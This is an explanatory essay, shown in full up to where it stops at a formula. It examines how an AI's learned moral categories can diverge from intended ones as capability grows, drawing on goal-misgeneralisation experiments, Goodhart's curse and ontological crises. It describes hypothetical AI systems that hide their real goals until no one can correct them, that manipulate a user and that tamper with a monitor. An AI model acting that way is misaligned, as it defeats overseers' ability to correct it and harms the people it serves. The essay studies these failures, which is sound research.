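# Whether an AI system's moral categories can diverge from the intended ones as it becomes more capable

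## The worry and the terms needed to state it

Developers often teach an AI system a distinction by example instead of by definition. They collect cases, ask people to label each one, and adjust the system until its labels match theirs. The method works for junk mail and for tumours on a scan, and developers can apply it just as easily to moral distinctions, such as whether a patient consented or whether a death was a killing. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious damage. A long-running worry in the field is that a system might draw a moral distinction where people want it on every test, become much more capable, and then draw it somewhere else.

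### A medical example

Suppose a hospital wants a system to vet care plans. Its doctors write up twelve thousand past cases and label the act in each one "treatment", "harm" or "killing". Amputating a gangrenous leg is labelled treatment, a careless overdose that ruins a patient's liver is labelled harm, and an injection given to stop a patient's heart is labelled killing. The developers train the system on ten thousand of the cases and test it on the other two thousand, where its labels all match the doctors'. The hospital then puts it to work with instructions never to approve a killing, and to approve a harm only if the expected benefit is larger. Some years later, the developers rebuild the system around a far stronger model, which has a better grasp of physiology than the doctors and draws up its own plans.

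"Treatment", "harm" and "killing" are moral categories, meaning classes with ethical consequences into which a system sorts acts or outcomes. The intended classification is the sorting that the designers meant the examples to convey. It covers more than the labelled cases, because the doctors had views about many cases they never wrote up. The learned rule is whatever the trained system computes when it assigns a case to a category. It can match every label and still be quite unlike anything a doctor would say. If, in the twelve thousand records, every act of killing permanently stopped the patient's heart and no other act did, then the rule "killing is whatever permanently stops the heart" would pass every test the hospital could build from its records.

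*Unnatural Categories*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes a hypothetical case that breaks this rule. A poison destroys most of a person's brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing, as long as a hospital supplies nutrition. Most people would call that poison fatal, but under the heartbeat rule it counts as "harm", which the hospital's system may approve in exchange for enough benefit.

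The rebuilt system differs from the old one in capability, which is how well a system models the world, finds plans and carries them out. More capability doesn't by itself make a system morally better or worse. The poison is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it meets later. If the rebuilt system moved the old amputation case from "treatment" to "harm", that would be reclassification, a change in the category a system assigns to a case it had already sorted. The poison involves no reclassification, since the old system never saw it. What matters to the patient is that the rebuilt system still sorts the poison differently from the way it was intended to.

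The term "intended classification" is less well defined than the others. Yudkowsky's essay also discusses Terri Schiavo, an American patient with brain damage so severe that people disagreed about whether ending her life support would be murder. An experiment can't settle that question unless people first agree on which facts matter morally. If the hospital's doctors disagreed about such a case, they had no shared answer for the system to get wrong. A system can diverge from the intended classification only where its designers had an answer, or would have reached one if asked.

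### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry has four parts, and it needs all of them:

1. The system learned its rule from a limited set of examples, which many other rules also fit.
2. Greater capability changes the rule, the descriptions that go into it, or the cases it meets.
3. Some of the resulting changes in sorting matter greatly to people.
4. Tests on the earlier, weaker system do not reveal them.

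Simple counting shows how much a limited set of examples leaves open. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 possible medical acts. If doctors label 500 of them as killing or not killing, 2⁵²⁴ ways of sorting the full set agree with every label. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* makes the same calculation for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and the number of ways to divide them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A learning method selects one sorting through its inductive bias, its built-in leaning towards some patterns over others. Nearly all of the possible sortings are gibberish that no sensible method would pick, and a trained network's bias could turn out to match a doctor's fairly well, so the count establishes only that the labels are not enough on their own.

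It is also hard to dispute that greater capability changes at least the cases a system has to judge. A system that can invent drugs will have to judge drugs that did not exist when the doctors wrote their labels. It is an open question how far the rule and the descriptions change too.

Yudkowsky expects the changes to fall where people would mind because he thinks moral categories are "unnatural", meaning that their boundaries depend sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws them. He compares the brain poison with one that withers a single kidney. Both destroy an organ, and a biologist who only wanted to predict what each does to a body would have no special reason to put them in different classes. People call the first fatal and the second merely dangerous because they care far more about brains than kidneys. In a companion essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, he writes that the boundaries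 of moral categories "are not predictively natural entities". If he's right, a system's categories need not get closer to the human ones as it gets better at predicting the world.

Many current systems do have a predictive reason to model where people draw moral lines, because they learn by predicting human writing, which is full of moral judgement. This reply to the worry is stronger now than it was in 2008. The rebuilt hospital system could probably forecast how the doctors would classify the brain poison, but that doesn't settle whether it would use the forecast to sort care plans or keep using the heartbeat rule.

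The claim about tests is the most disputed of the four, because some critics hold that rigorous testing in a confined setting would catch the problem before release.

### Three routes, and deception

Capability could move the line in three ways. In the hospital they would look like this:

- The same learned rule meets new cases: the rebuilt system designs a drug that destroys the brain and spares the heart, and the old rule files it under "harm".
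- The system redescribes old cases: it comes to model a patient as an unbroken process in the brain, deep anaesthesia breaks the process, and routine surgery now counts as "killing".
- The system revises the rule by reasoning: it compares switching off a ventilator with giving a lethal injection, finds no difference it can defend, and puts both in one category.

Redescription of the general kind in the anaesthesia case is common in science. As *Dreams of Friendliness* points out, people once didn't know that they were made of cells, and a more powerful mind may divide the world into parts that nobody has yet noticed. The system then has to translate an instruction about patients and injuries into terms that may include neither. Unlike the other two, revision by reasoning need not be a mistake. People have also changed their moral categories through argument, sometimes for the better, and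 the designers might come to agree with the system about the ventilator, or they might be horrified.

None of these routes involves lying. During its tests the hospital system applied its rule, got the doctors' answer and reported it. A deceptive system would have sorted the cases in its own way from the start and reported the doctors' answers because it expected the developers to alter it otherwise. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates the two semi-formally. Let V measure how good an outcome is by people's true values, with zero standing for never having run the system, and let U be whatever the system in fact maximises. While the system is weak it picks the option with the highest U from a narrow set, and later it picks from a much wider one. The entry then compares three expectations:

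| | Honest system with wider options later | Deceptive system |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmers expect of V, early on | above zero | above zero |
| What the system expects of V, early on | above zero | below zero |
| What the system expects of V, later | below zero | below zero |

The two columns differ only in the middle row, and the programmers can't tell them apart by the system's behavior, because both systems could have the same clean test record. The remedies differ, because a perfect lie detector would expose the deceptive system but find nothing in the honest one, which has no hidden judgement.

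One condition can also turn into the other. In a fable on Arbital, programmers train a system to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its tasks well. Once it controls some robots, it discovers that tickling people also works, and the programmers correct it. Later it works out that giving people heroin would produce even more smiles, foresees another correction, and behaves impeccably until nobody can stop it. Its good behavior was honest at first and later became deceptive, but it looks the same from outside.

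### Where the question came from

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of acceptable moral choices, began working on learning from cases long before any system was powerful enough to cause concern. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down designer tries to program an ethical theory into the machine, while a bottom-up designer tries to evolve or imitate whatever produces moral judgement in people. Learning becomes attractive when designers can no longer foresee every situation. The magazine Yale Scientific, in an account of Wallach's ideas, gives the example of a care robot whose patient refuses medication. If the robot has little autonomy, its designers can anticipate such situations and program a response to each, but they can't list them all once it has more.

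The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried machine learning from moral cases on a very small scale. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an introductory experiment with 22 training cases, in which it was permissible for Jack to kill Jill if this saved innocent lives, but not if it made him a lot of money. In later work, Guarini trained a network with 24 hidden units on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. The network received each case one phrase at a time, from a stock of two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. He trained it to classify allowing someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same reason as impermissible.

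When Guarini examined the network's internal representation of the cases, the permissible and impermissible ones were clearly separated. Yet he also found a way of comparing them that made one of the forbidden killings more similar to the permitted cases than to the other forbidden ones. So even in 24 units, a case can belong to one category while resembling another, which is roughly the condition a later reclassification would need. Guarini wanted to understand how analogy works in moral reasoning, and the experiment shouldn't be read as a plan for governing powerful machines. His tests also used the same short list of phrases as his training, so they couldn't show how the network would classify an act or motive outside that list.

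According to Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach doubted that a pure bottom-up approach, which relies on learning alone, or a pure top-down one would work, and they argued for a hybrid.

A sharper dispute began over a proposal Bill Hibbard made in 2001. He suggested that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers should then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would hardly mistake a molecular picture for a smile. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that the machine need not be making a mistake, because the original training pictures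 are consistent both with counting the tiny faces as smiles and with leaving them out, and only human preferences make one of these correct.

Yudkowsky's medical version of the argument is the better one. He suggests that a system shown pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece will learn nothing about whether switching off life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept breathing with most of their brain gone, so the considerations that people now bring to such cases would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures, and a system could not learn them from the data. Yudkowsky was more optimistic in an earlier mailing-list post, *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*. There he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping abstract moral categories stable, provided that programmers kept giving feedback and tied the categories to concrete ones.

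In a 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that rewarding a machine for the right behaviour may produce that behaviour in tests without guaranteeing it elsewhere, because the processes behind it may be very different from those that lead a person to act similarly. They repeated an example in which a machine excuses a killing by redefining its units of time. They still listed value learning, in which a machine infers what people want, among the most promising long-term approaches.

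In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked how learned versions of high-level human concepts would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts". They suggested that if a system could learn some concepts reliably, developers might use those concepts to set limits on very capable machines. They noted that little work existed on the topic.

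These authors were all writing about machines that did not exist. By late 2026 AI models exceed most people in some fields, so part of the change in capability they imagined has begun. The change is uneven, and skill in one field doesn't show that a model's moral categories have changed. But researchers can now give the same moral cases to weaker and stronger models and compare the answers, which nobody could do with Guarini's 24 units.

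## How the same learned rule can fail on new cases

The hospital system that equates killing with stopping the heart can keep the same rule for years and still become dangerous. Its training labels fit both that rule and the doctors' idea of killing, and training happened to produce the rule. If somebody then invents a poison that kills without stopping the heart, the system won't count its use as killing. This is the most ordinary way for a system's moral categories to diverge from the intended ones, and researchers have reproduced its basic mechanism in small systems.

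### What the labels leave open

If ten yes-or-no facts describe any medical act, as in the earlier count, there are 1,024 possible acts. Labeling 100 of them leaves 924 unlabeled, so 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit every label. Even labeling 1,000 would leave 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million.

Exactly half of the rules that fit the 100 labels classify any given unlabelled act as a killing, because the labels place no constraint on that act. Somebody who knew only that a system had passed its tests, and who gave every fitting rule equal weight, would therefore have even odds of predicting its verdict on a new act. Real systems do far better than that on new cases because the learner also has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some fitting rules over others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the same network can both score well in training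 and behave differently later, and that which one the developers get depends on this bias and on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from.

They also work through a case small enough to check by hand. A program learns to book flights by watching a traveller choose. It scores each flight on price, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Both times it watches, the traveller takes a non-stop night flight. The first costs 7, and she passes over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. She actually dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, with weights of −5 for a stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of price. But weights of −5, +2 and +1, which favour night flights and higher prices, explain both choices just as well. If a program with those weights has to choose between a non-stop day flight at 4 and a non-stop night flight at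 9, it books the night flight, which it scores at 11 against 4. The traveller would prefer the day flight, since her own weights score it at −4 and the night flight at −12.

A learner that prefers simple rules will sometimes learn the human one, but not always. "The heart stops for good" is one fact out of ten, while the doctors' idea of killing draws on several, some of which matter only in combination with others. A learner that favours short rules will judge by the heartbeat for as long as that fits the labels. Favouring predictive rules doesn't reliably help either, because what predicts the label in medical records can be something no doctor would mention. Shah and colleagues recount that one skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Another system, which read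 chest X-rays, was more likely to predict pneumonia when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients.

### The moved coin

Those classifiers only attach labels, but when a system acts on what it has learned, the same failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which developers give a program (an "agent") a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjust it towards whatever behaviour earned the reward.

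Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped and dodged expertly, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

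The reward was correct, since the agent earned points if and only if it got the coin. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from misspecification, in which the developers reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single system can have both problems. If the hospital's doctors had mislabelled some killings as treatment, that would be misspecification, and correcting the labels still would not rule out the heartbeat rule.

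Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or to move right, rather than to get the coin. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 runs in which it got that far, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right. Yet the part of its network that estimates how promising a position is gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent's score barely changed. It seems to have collected coins mostly by bumping into them.

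Small changes to training can prevent this failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to pursue coins anywhere. Unlabelled examples may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without any reward information. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had designed the failure themselves. The hospital would have to think of including cases where heartbeat and brain function differ before it encountered one.

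A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the effect of the bias more directly. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so either object could count as "the same thing". The agent went for the gem, which matched the original goal in colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

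The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that an agent which loses track of a coin is just a bad agent. Langosco and colleagues require that some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed set of reactions does, and that the reward is still low. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a plain breakdown. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always chose a wrong order, the agent could observe its penalties but still followed the guide closely, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

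Language models can also misapply a learned rule. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the missing values and then answers. Given "6 + 2", with nothing missing, it asked "What's 6?" They also consider a case involving a moral category, in which InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative regardless of harm. But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

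These experiments don't measure how often such failures happen. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to fail, and the coin experiment did not involve moral categories. But the experiments do show that a system can be trained with a correct reward, pass every test its developers give it on 100,000 varied levels, and still have learned the wrong thing.

A more capable system may understand what its user wants and still pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the Covid pandemic from a user who always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would rather have a video call. If its learned goal is "book restaurants", it can use that knowledge to argue her into going to a restaurant. They observe that every training period has countless features that never vary, such as the absence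 of a pandemic, and that any of them can become part of the learned goal. In the hospital's records, the link between brain death and a stopped heart was one of those features.

### Training in several stages

The CoinRun agent was trained in one stage, but developers train modern language models in several, some of which are meant to instil values. A rule learned in an early stage may therefore still be present when a later stage begins.

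Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again on a different object. They tested each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs and recording which object the agent reached first. One score per object was enough to predict which of two an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, even though the agents had only ever pursued one goal at a time and had no obvious reason to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

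Shape generally influenced the networks more than colour did, the reverse of what the yellow gem result had suggested. Both teams used the same broad type of image-processing network, the same training algorithm and mazes, yet found opposite biases. A network's general design may therefore not be enough to predict its bias.

Values learned in the first round of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the goal object's value reaches a fixed target. For example, if the target is 2 and every feature is equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A second round, on a red ring, starts with a value of 1 from "red", so it adds only 0.5 each to "red" and "ring". The red ring is now worth 2, but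 the red cross is worth 2.5, so the agent prefers the old goal to the new one.

The measured agents behaved broadly this way. An old feature grew stronger if it appeared again, and it hindered the learning of new ones. If a care-plan system worked like that, retraining it on brain deaths might add a weak consideration about brains to a strong one about hearts. Training order had a real but modest effect, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted preferences almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, in a toy world, so I'd treat the hospital version as a guess.

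*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which the rival rules are visible. The researchers taught a small language model to play two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked A correctly and refuses those marked B, while "Bob" does the opposite. After training on 1,500 sample answers, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, and the model replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, which were the same questions with a different mark. Rewarding B instead made the model behave like Bob. The model had not lost the ability to answer, since the original model got about 65% right before any of this training.

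The experiment comes with a mathematical analysis that treats the model as a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours and lets training adjust only the weights. Behaviours that earn less reward than the best ones shrink towards zero weight. If several tie for best, the one with the largest starting weight extends its lead for as long as worse behaviours still have weight. Two rules about killing that agree on every training case are tied in this way, so in this idealised setting training enlarges whatever lead one of them had at the start. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the conflict deliberately and fairly call the result an existence proof. It shows that training scores can improve while performance collapses elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models where nobody has planted a conflict.

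### More capability, more options

In the examples so far, researchers created the new cases by moving a coin or changing a mark, but a capable system produces new cases on its own.

In two of the small simulated worlds that Shah and colleagues built, an agent learned a rule that failed in new situations. In one, the agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields, which left it with fewer apples. In the other world, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always helped. Once it was skilled enough to chop trees faster than they grew back,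 it usually felled them all and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint.

Yudkowsky's old worry about a machine that maximises smiles has the same structure. While the machine is weak, the acts that produce smiles are also the useful ones. Besides the heroin, Arbital lists stretching people's mouths with steel fingers and making realistic models of smiling faces among the options that greater capability would add. The system still ranks options by the same measure, but a different option now ranks highest. Yudkowsky's version ends with a galaxy full of microscopic faces because, if only smiles count, making a whole person uses far more resources than a smile needs. The smile that satisfies the measure with the fewest resources will be very small and won't belong to a person.

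De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people's behaviour can reveal only a fraction of what they care about. For example, he has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could have learned from his behaviour that he doesn't want one there. A program that picks the next song only needs to be right about songs, but the more outcomes a system can bring about, the more of them it has to evaluate correctly. Statistics about past choices help least with unprecedented outcomes.

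He thinks the problem is solvable, though, and his answer is the best reply to the argument from counting. People want most things for the sake of other things, so a system that understands their reasons can work out a value it has never observed. For example, if having flu is worth −100 to someone, and a vaccine cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, then being vaccinated is worth −10 − (−40) = +30 to her, even if she has never mentioned vaccines. By the same reasoning, the system can infer that someone it has never observed wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either.

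This would handle the heartbeat rule fairly well, because a system that had learned why doctors mind a stopped heart would see that the brain poison has the same effect on the things they care about. But the chain of reasons has to end in things people value for their own sake, and the dispute over a patient like Terri Schiavo is about which things those are. De Font-Reaulx also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the system already aims to satisfy whatever values it infers. The restaurant-booking assistant could infer its user's wishes correctly without aiming to satisfy them.

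### Why patched faults can return

When developers catch a bad verdict, they can add that case to the training data with the right label. In the counting example this helps very little, because one new label only halves the number of rules that fit the data, from 2⁹²⁴ to 2⁹²³.

Arbital predicts that the fault will come back as the nearest option the patch doesn't cover. Say the hospital discovers the brain poison and teaches its system that destroying brain tissue is killing. The system's next drug leaves the tissue intact but permanently stops its activity. The hospital bans that too, and the next drug allows one second of brain activity each day. The developers remove every fault they can see, but which faults they can see depends on what the system can do at the time, and a more capable version searches options they never checked.

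Barzdukas and colleagues marked questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a model three behaviours. In each, the model answers every question up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. At first the model mostly refused questions from after 2024. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 fixed 2025 but not 2026, and rewarding them for 2026 fixed 2026 but not 2027, where accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

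In the coin experiment, by contrast, training with a few relocated coins got the agent to pursue coins in places where it had never seen one. The results differed because of what else each system could easily learn. Going for the coin was an easy rule, and a handful of examples was enough to make "run right" the worse choice. In the year experiment, the researchers had not given the model any behaviour that involved answering in every year, so the easiest way to earn the new reward was to move the cut-off. A patch for the brain poison would generalise if the system could already easily use something close to the doctors' concept. Language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about death, may well have such a concept. It is harder to say whether training would select it, and developers can't find out from success on the patched cases, which is evidence only about cases like the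 ones they tested.

### Goodhart's curse in numbers

A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan doesn't select cases at random, so we can't assume it will rarely encounter the few unusual ones where its rule is wrong.

A system that selects for the highest score on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. Yudkowsky named this "Goodhart's curse", and *Goodhart's Curse* presents it as a combination of two older ideas. Goodhart's law holds that a measure gets worse once people aim at it. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made lines of code an even worse measure of their productivity. The optimizer's curse is a purely statistical effect, in which the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high.

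The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case where each option has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option's score is the sum of the two, and the system picks the option with the highest score.

| Options searched | Winner's score | Error in the score | Winner's true value | True value if it could choose by true value |
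|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The error grows with the search, from about 1.1 to about 3.4, so anyone who took the winning score at face value would badly overestimate the true value. But the true value grows by exactly as much, because value and error have the same spread and each contributes half of the winning score on average. If the errors are three times as large, the search becomes very inefficient, and the best of a million has a score of 15.4 but a true value of only 1.5. That is still better than searching among ten, so the curse alone doesn't prove that a powerful optimiser ends in disaster. *The reverse Goodhart problem* makes the same distinction. Aiming at a substitute is bound to do less well than aiming at the real goal, but the further claim that the real goal must eventually suffer a decline is false for many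 pairs of goal and substitute.

The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. In a normal distribution they are so rare that an option with a huge score nearly always has a high true value as well as a large error in its favor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds any size x above 1 with probability 1/x². Among options that score over 10, the average true value is about 5.1 with normal errors and about 0.2 with these heavy-tailed ones. Among options that score over 100, the averages are about 50 and 0.02. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from a single enormous error than from a high true value, so the options that reach it usually have ordinary true values.

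*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If error and true value are independent, the error's tail is thin enough, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the options that clear the bar rises without limit as the bar goes up. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average falls back to the average of all options, which is no better than picking at random.

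Kwa and colleagues were mainly concerned with a safeguard used when training language models on human feedback. Developers first build a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model away from answers on which the reward model is unreliable, they penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. If the reward model overrates some rare answer by a million points, giving that answer once in 100,000 replies adds 10 points to the average score. The penalty is tiny because the language model's behaviour has hardly changed, and the higher score doesn't benefit people.

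Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two real reward models by scoring tens of thousands of text samples. The scores mostly looked normal or at least light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They then searched for text with extremely high scores and found little. Using their best find in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, while greatly increasing divergence. These results are reassuring for those two models, but both were small by 2024 standards, and other models may differ. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

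The reassuring theorem also requires error and value to be independent, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. It looks especially doubtful for moral categories. Heroin scores well as a source of smiles because of its effects on people, and those effects also do the damage, so the error and the damage have a common cause. In the hospital example, a plan that kills in a way the heartbeat rule classifies as mere "harm" gets too small a penalty, so the search will favour it over an equally effective plan whose killing is classified correctly. Even in the heavy-tailed result, true value only falls back to average, but here it could fall well below average.

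Leaving something out of the score can have the same effect. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, omitting any term from a reward makes it possible to raise the reward while lowering true value. This can happen because resources are limited. Suppose a hospital ward has a fixed budget and its score counts successful operations but not pain relief. Every pound moved from morphine to surgery then improves the score. A weak planner might never notice this, but a strong one will keep moving money until there is no morphine left.

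### Old cases keep their verdicts

All of these failures require a case that the system's training didn't cover. If the coin is put back at the end of the level, the CoinRun agent collects it as reliably as before. The Alice model did change its answers to questions it had once answered correctly, but only because further training had changed which behaviour it expressed. An unchanged rule must give the same verdict when it receives the same description of an act, however powerful the rest of the system becomes.

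So this route can explain how the rebuilt hospital system comes to approve the brain poison. It can't explain why the same system would reclassify the amputation of a gangrenous leg as harm after always classifying it as treatment. That would happen only if the description of the amputation or the rule changed.

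## How a changed picture of the world moves familiar cases into other categories

An AI system applies a moral rule to a description of an act. When a hospital's AI system judges an amputation, for example, it applies its rule to a description such as "surgeon removes lower left leg, tissue dead, patient asleep". If D is the part of the system that turns events into descriptions, and R is the rule that turns descriptions into categories, then the verdict on a case is R(D(case)). A change in D can therefore move an old case into a new category even if R stays the same.

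Greater capability tends to change D, because a system gets better at prediction partly by finding better things and properties to describe the world with. For example, a system that tracks infections and blood chemistry will predict how a patient will do over the next week better than one that tracks fever and pallor. The set of things and properties a system uses is called its ontology. Engineers could therefore move the amputation into "harm" just by improving the system's model of physiology, without changing any of its moral rules.

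### A microsecond to live

The example that Sotala and Yampolskiy repeated, in which a machine excuses a killing by redefining its units of time, comes from *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The machine accepts the premise that killing someone painlessly for the sake of some other good is no crime if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. The premise sounds reasonable because a microsecond of life is worth next to nothing, but it covers many more people if the machine is free to redefine millennia as seconds.

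Taken literally, the swap is milder than it sounds. If a millennium counts as one second, a microsecond lasts a millionth of a millennium, or about 8.8 hours, so the machine could kill any patient it expected to die within that time. For it to kill a healthy person with fifty years left, a microsecond would have to last fifty years.

The paper calls the example trivial. Nothing in the world depends on which unit a clock uses, and a careful system that changed its clock would convert the premise too. The old microsecond would become about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of a new second, and every verdict would stay the same. The machine in the example goes wrong because it changes its descriptions without translating the rule.

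Converting a millennium into seconds takes only multiplication, but a term like "electron" may have no equivalent in a new theory of physics. The paper discusses how to control an "Oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions, by giving it explicit rules. It proposes defining space and time first, because many other terms depend on them, including how long a pain lasts and whether the machine has stayed in its box. It then considers a harder case, in which the Oracle discovers a new theory of physics, realises that "electrons" or "wave-functions" don't exist, and treats every restriction written in those terms as meaningless.

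*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that learned concepts will survive a changed picture of the world somewhat better than written definitions. A machine that learned about time from a ticking clock depends less on having an exactly correct definition of time. This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, whose system learned from examples. The paper also warns that people can't be sure a concept still means the same thing once the machine leaves training and takes on a new role. It tests neither claim with an experiment.

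### De Blanc's method

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the standard formal treatment of the translation problem. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in an ontology it has since replaced. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell how well it is doing. People can go through something similar. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong describes a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that no longer make sense.

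Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which remain well defined when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. In the hospital, the goal "keep the monitor showing a heartbeat" would remain well defined however the system's understanding of physiology changed, but the system could achieve it by rewiring the monitor.

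His own approach uses finite state models. The world is in one of n hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a signal that depends only on the new state. One table of probabilities per action, T, describes how the world moves between states, and another table, A, describes which signals each state produces. The old and new ontologies may have different numbers of states, but they share the same actions and signals because the agent's body hasn't changed.

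The designers have given every state of the old ontology a utility, a number that measures how good it is. The states of the new ontology have no utilities yet. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ that translates each new state into old ones, and gives the new state the utility of its translation. If the translation is a mixture, such as 70% one old state and 30% another, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities.

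The map has to come from the structure of the two models alone. The names of the states don't count. If the two ontologies are the same up to relabelling, φ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly the same, φ should be nearly that. To make this precise, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new, here called ψ, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each ontology simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new ontology by way of the old one, the agent translates its state with φ, looks up the action in the old table, and translates the result back with ψ. The best pair of maps minimises this total, where 0 marks the old ontology, 1 the new one, and x runs over the actions:

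Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

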